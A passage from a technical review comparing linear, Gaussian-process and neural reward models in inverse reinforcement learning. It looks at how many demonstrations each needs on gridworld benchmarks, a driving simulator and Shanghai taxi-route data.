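| Li and Burdick (2017) | Objectworld on a 5 × 5 grid | Distances to colours, in steps | Correlation with the true reward |

All four varied the number of demonstrations and plotted the results as curves. Their text reports which method did better, but rarely by how much.

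### With and without the right features

The comparison in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* comes closest to isolating the effect of the features. A simulated expert moves across a plane where the reward has a hill in the centre and four pits around it, and the reward also penalizes effort. The learner receives 25 features, each a smooth bump centred on a point of an evenly spaced grid. Both a linear reward and a Gaussian process led to the correct policy, but the linear reward needed fewer examples because a weighted sum of the bumps comes close to the true reward.

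In the second task, the reward depends in the same way on the position of a robot arm's tip. When the features were only the tip's two coordinates, the Gaussian process learned the reward and the linear method failed. A weighted sum of two coordinates is a tilted plane, which has no hill in the middle. Changing the features therefore raised the linear reward's misfit from near zero to a level that no number of examples could overcome.

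Levine and Koltun fitted both rewards with the same local approximation. The maximum entropy likelihood of a list of actions u is exp(R(u)), where R is the total reward, divided by the integral of exp(R) over all possible lists, which is impractical to compute when there are many state variables. The approximation replaces R around the demonstrated actions with a quadratic that has the same slope g and curvature H. The integral then has a simple formula, and the log-likelihood is about

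½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log|−H| − (k/2) log 2π,

where k is the number of action values in the demonstration. At a peak the curvature is negative, so the first term penalises rewards under which a small change in the actions would have been an improvement. The second term favours sharp peaks. If there is one action and the expert misses the peak by 0.1, the most likely size of the curvature is 1/0.1² = 100. If the expert misses by 0.2, it is 25. As with the two-action agent, the expert's errors reveal the magnitude of the reward.

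The approximation compares a demonstration only with nearby alternatives, so it can learn from a driver who took every bend perfectly but chose the wrong road. Suppose R has two equally wide peaks with heights of 2 and 5, and the expert is on the lower one. The exact model gives that peak only about 5% of the probability, so the demonstration counts heavily against this reward. The local approximation gives the same score regardless of the other peak's height. When the examples on the plane were only locally optimal, two older methods never reached the expert's policy, even with more examples. But if the expert did choose the best road, the approximation doesn't use that information, so either reward class might need fewer examples with an exact likelihood.

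Levine and Koltun also recorded people driving in a simulator, with sixteen 13-second examples of each of three styles, or about three and a half minutes per style. The Gaussian process averaged 158.1 km/h for the aggressive style, compared with the driver's 158.2. It was less accurate for the driver who followed other cars closely, averaging 97.5 km/h compared with the driver's 115.3. They didn't fit a linear reward to these recordings, so the results don't show whether the extra flexibility was necessary.

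### Objectworld and Binaryworld

In 2011, Levine and colleagues tested their Gaussian process method on Objectworld, a grid of coloured objects. Wulfmeier and colleagues later used Objectworld to compare that method with a linear reward model and a neural network. The linear model could not reproduce the reward pattern. The Gaussian process did well with few demonstrations. Wulfmeier and colleagues report that the network caught up quickly as the number grew, but they don't say how many demonstrations this took or claim that the network then did better. With 64 demonstrations, the Gaussian process and the network both produced much better reward maps than the linear model. When the researchers added irrelevant colours, the network overfitted slightly more than the Gaussian process.

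On Binaryworld, where the reward depends on how many of nine cells are blue, the network did better than the Gaussian process, which needed more demonstrations to perform well. Wulfmeier and colleagues don't report a sample size at which the network began to do better. With 128 demonstrations, the Gaussian process found the right reward for some colour patterns it had seen but was inaccurate for new ones.

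There are 512 possible patterns. A method that learned each pattern's reward separately would have to visit about 1,530 random cells to encounter 95% of the patterns, even if one visit to each were enough. A network that learns that the reward depends only on the number of blue cells can apply what it learns from one pattern to all the others with the same number.

A fourth method, by Choi and Kim, builds its own features by joining simple conditions with "and". It did about as well as the Gaussian process on Objectworld, where the reward depends on being near two colours at once, but poorly on Binaryworld, where it would need 512 such combinations. So a method more flexible than a linear reward can still be the wrong choice if its flexibility doesn't suit the task.

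Jin and colleagues justified their deep Gaussian process partly by arguing that most deep models need too much data for inverse reinforcement learning. But they compared it with an ordinary Gaussian process and linear methods, not with Wulfmeier and colleagues' network, so their experiments don't test that argument. In their driving simulation, where the reward depends jointly on the car's speed and its distance from the police, both Gaussian processes beat the linear methods. With 64 demonstrations, the deep version produced the policy least likely to speed.

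### A large network on a small grid

In 2017, Li and Burdick compared six methods, including linear and neural maximum entropy methods and two of their own, one with a network and one with a Gaussian process. They attributed the uneven accuracy of their results to overfitting. This is plausible because their grid had only 25 cells, and so 25 rewards to learn, while a network of the shape they describe would have a few hundred weights with ten features, for example. They suggested early stopping as a remedy but reported no test of it, and testing a smaller network would also have been useful. Chance may have contributed too, since they generated a different set of trajectories for each sample size.

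Their own two methods are hard to compare with the others because the flexible function in them doesn't represent the reward. It represents f(s) = r(s) + γV(s), the reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The reward comes from

r(s) = f(s) − γ × (the highest average of f over next states that any action gives).

This avoids solving the decision problem in every round of training, but an error in f at one state can cause errors in the reward at other states. For example, if moves are deterministic, γ = 0.9 and f is 0.1 too high in the best room, the calculated reward is 0.09 too low in every other room from which the agent would move there. A smooth f also doesn't guarantee a smooth reward. The experiment therefore compares ways of representing the problem as well as reward classes. The Gaussian process result depends on the supporting states too, which Li and Burdick picked at random.

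### What the gridworld curves cannot show

The features in these grids often contain most of the answer. In Wulfmeier and colleagues' Objectworld, let a be 1 if a cell is within three cells of the first colour and 0 otherwise, and let b be 1 if it is within two cells of the second. If the positive and negative rewards are 1 and −1, the reward is

−a + 2ab.

One of their two feature sets already includes a and b. A linear reward fails only because it lacks the product ab, and adding that feature would make it exact. On Binaryworld, a linear reward would be exact with two added features, marking cells with exactly four and exactly five blue neighbours (counting the cell itself). The comparison between reward classes therefore depends on which features the experimenter chooses. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, outside simulations, the features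 inevitably miss things the expert cared about. No benchmark can show in advance how large the resulting error will be for a new agent.

The learner also knows the dynamics in all four comparisons. If it had the wrong dynamics, a flexible reward might predict better just by compensating for the error. For example, if the learner doesn't know that floods have cut off a meadow, a network can give the meadow a low reward and correctly predict that the animals won't go there. A linear reward based on grass and distance can't do this, so it predicts worse even if its weights describe the animals' tastes correctly.

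Differences in tuning can matter as much as the reward class. Jin and colleagues ran every method except their own using software from Levine and colleagues. *CWAE-IRL* (2019) compares a new method with linear and deep maximum entropy methods on a 10 × 10 Objectworld, using unmodified code from GitHub. The linear method failed completely, and the deep one tended to give negative rewards to areas rarely visited in the demonstrations. Settings chosen for another task may have caused some of those errors, and researchers usually spend more time tuning a new method than its rivals.

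Results from different Objectworlds also cannot be pooled, because Jin and colleagues define the reward with different distances and Li and Burdick use a much smaller grid. On a 5 × 5 grid, an area within three cells of the centre covers at least 21 of the 25 cells, so the pattern is much simpler than on a 32 × 32 grid.

Good returns also don't prove that the learned reward is correct. Suppose there are five rooms in a row, with a reward of 1 in the last and 0 in the others. A learned reward that rises evenly from 0 in the first room to 1 in the last sends the agent to the same place, so it loses nothing by the measure used in 2012 and 2015, but its correlation with the true reward, the measure used in 2017, is only 0.71. In Jin and colleagues' Binaryworld results, the ordinary Gaussian process likewise earned satisfactory returns on the training grid, although its reward map differed visibly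 from the true one.

Wulfmeier et al. and Jin et al. also tested the rewards on new grids. These tests show whether the reward still follows the features when the colours are in new places. They don't test new dynamics, because the agent's actions still work the same way.

### Taxi routes in Shanghai

The most informative comparison with human data is *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (2022), by Zhao and Liang. They kept 24,470 trips of at least 15 road links from six days of GPS records of occupied taxis in Shanghai, on a network of 712 links. They trained each model on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 trips and compared its predicted routes with held-out trips. One measure, the edit distance, counts the changes needed to turn a predicted route into a real one.

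Their main method is a version of AIRL with a neural reward. They compared it with recursive logit, in which the driver is soft-optimal for a linear reward based on the length and type of each road and the direction of each turn. On destinations that did not appear in the training data, the network was already better with 100 trips. Its lead grew with 1,000 trips, and its results improved only slightly more with 10,000. The linear model's results hardly changed as the number of trips rose, as the schematic predicts for a model whose remaining error is mostly misfit.

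The two methods didn't have the same information, so this is weaker evidence than it seems that a flexible reward can win on a small dataset. The network's features included the shortest distance to the destination and the number of turns on the way. Recursive logit takes the rest of the route into account by planning, but its reward for a road can't depend on where the taxi is going. Without the destination features, the network did much worse, and ordinary AIRL produced routes that could loop without ever arriving. The network's training also generated 8,192 samples on the road map in each of 1,000 rounds, even when there were only 100 real trips. Fitting the network to those trips took about 100 minutes, plus 64 minutes to prepare the features, compared with 22 seconds for recursive logit.

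Zhao and Liang also ran a cleaner test of the reward class, using two models that treat a whole route as a single choice among the five shortest paths. One scores each path with a linear function and the other with a two-layer network, but both use the same features and candidate paths. They performed similarly, so the network's flexibility didn't clearly help with 10,000 trips or obviously hurt with 100. Zhao and Liang suggest that more sophisticated features might change this, and that the short list of candidate paths may have limited the network's performance.

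Learning a reward took less data than copying actions (behavioural cloning). On new destinations, behavioural cloning was much worse than the other models with 100 or 1,000 trips and caught up with the neural reward only at 10,000. The neural reward did nearly as well with 1,000 trips as with 10,000, so it needed roughly a tenth as many trips as behavioural cloning.

Nobody knows the drivers' true rewards, so all these scores measure how well routes are predicted. The distance remaining to the destination had by far the largest average effect on the learned reward. This effect may not reflect a separate preference, because a driver who dislikes only the length of each road would also keep getting closer to the destination. Shaping can also turn one reward into the other.

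Computing time can prevent comparisons of this kind. Li and Burdick also analysed the movements of six patients with spinal cord injuries, using a model with 80,000 states. They fitted only their own neural method, which they estimated would take about a minute, compared with two to four weeks for the other methods.

No known study from 2025 or 2026 varies both the reward class and the number of demonstrations. Anahtarci and colleagues compared a kernel reward with a linear one in 2025 but didn't establish how many demonstrations each needs. Tests of GenPQR that year varied the number of trajectories but compared estimation methods instead of reward classes. The 159 mouse recordings that Wu and colleagues analysed could support a small version of the missing experiment. A researcher could fit linear, kernel and neural rewards to 20, 40 and 80 of the recordings, giving each the same features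 and tuning time, and compare their predictions on the rest. The dopamine measurements would then offer a partial check on whether the class that best predicts the movements also recovers the best reward.
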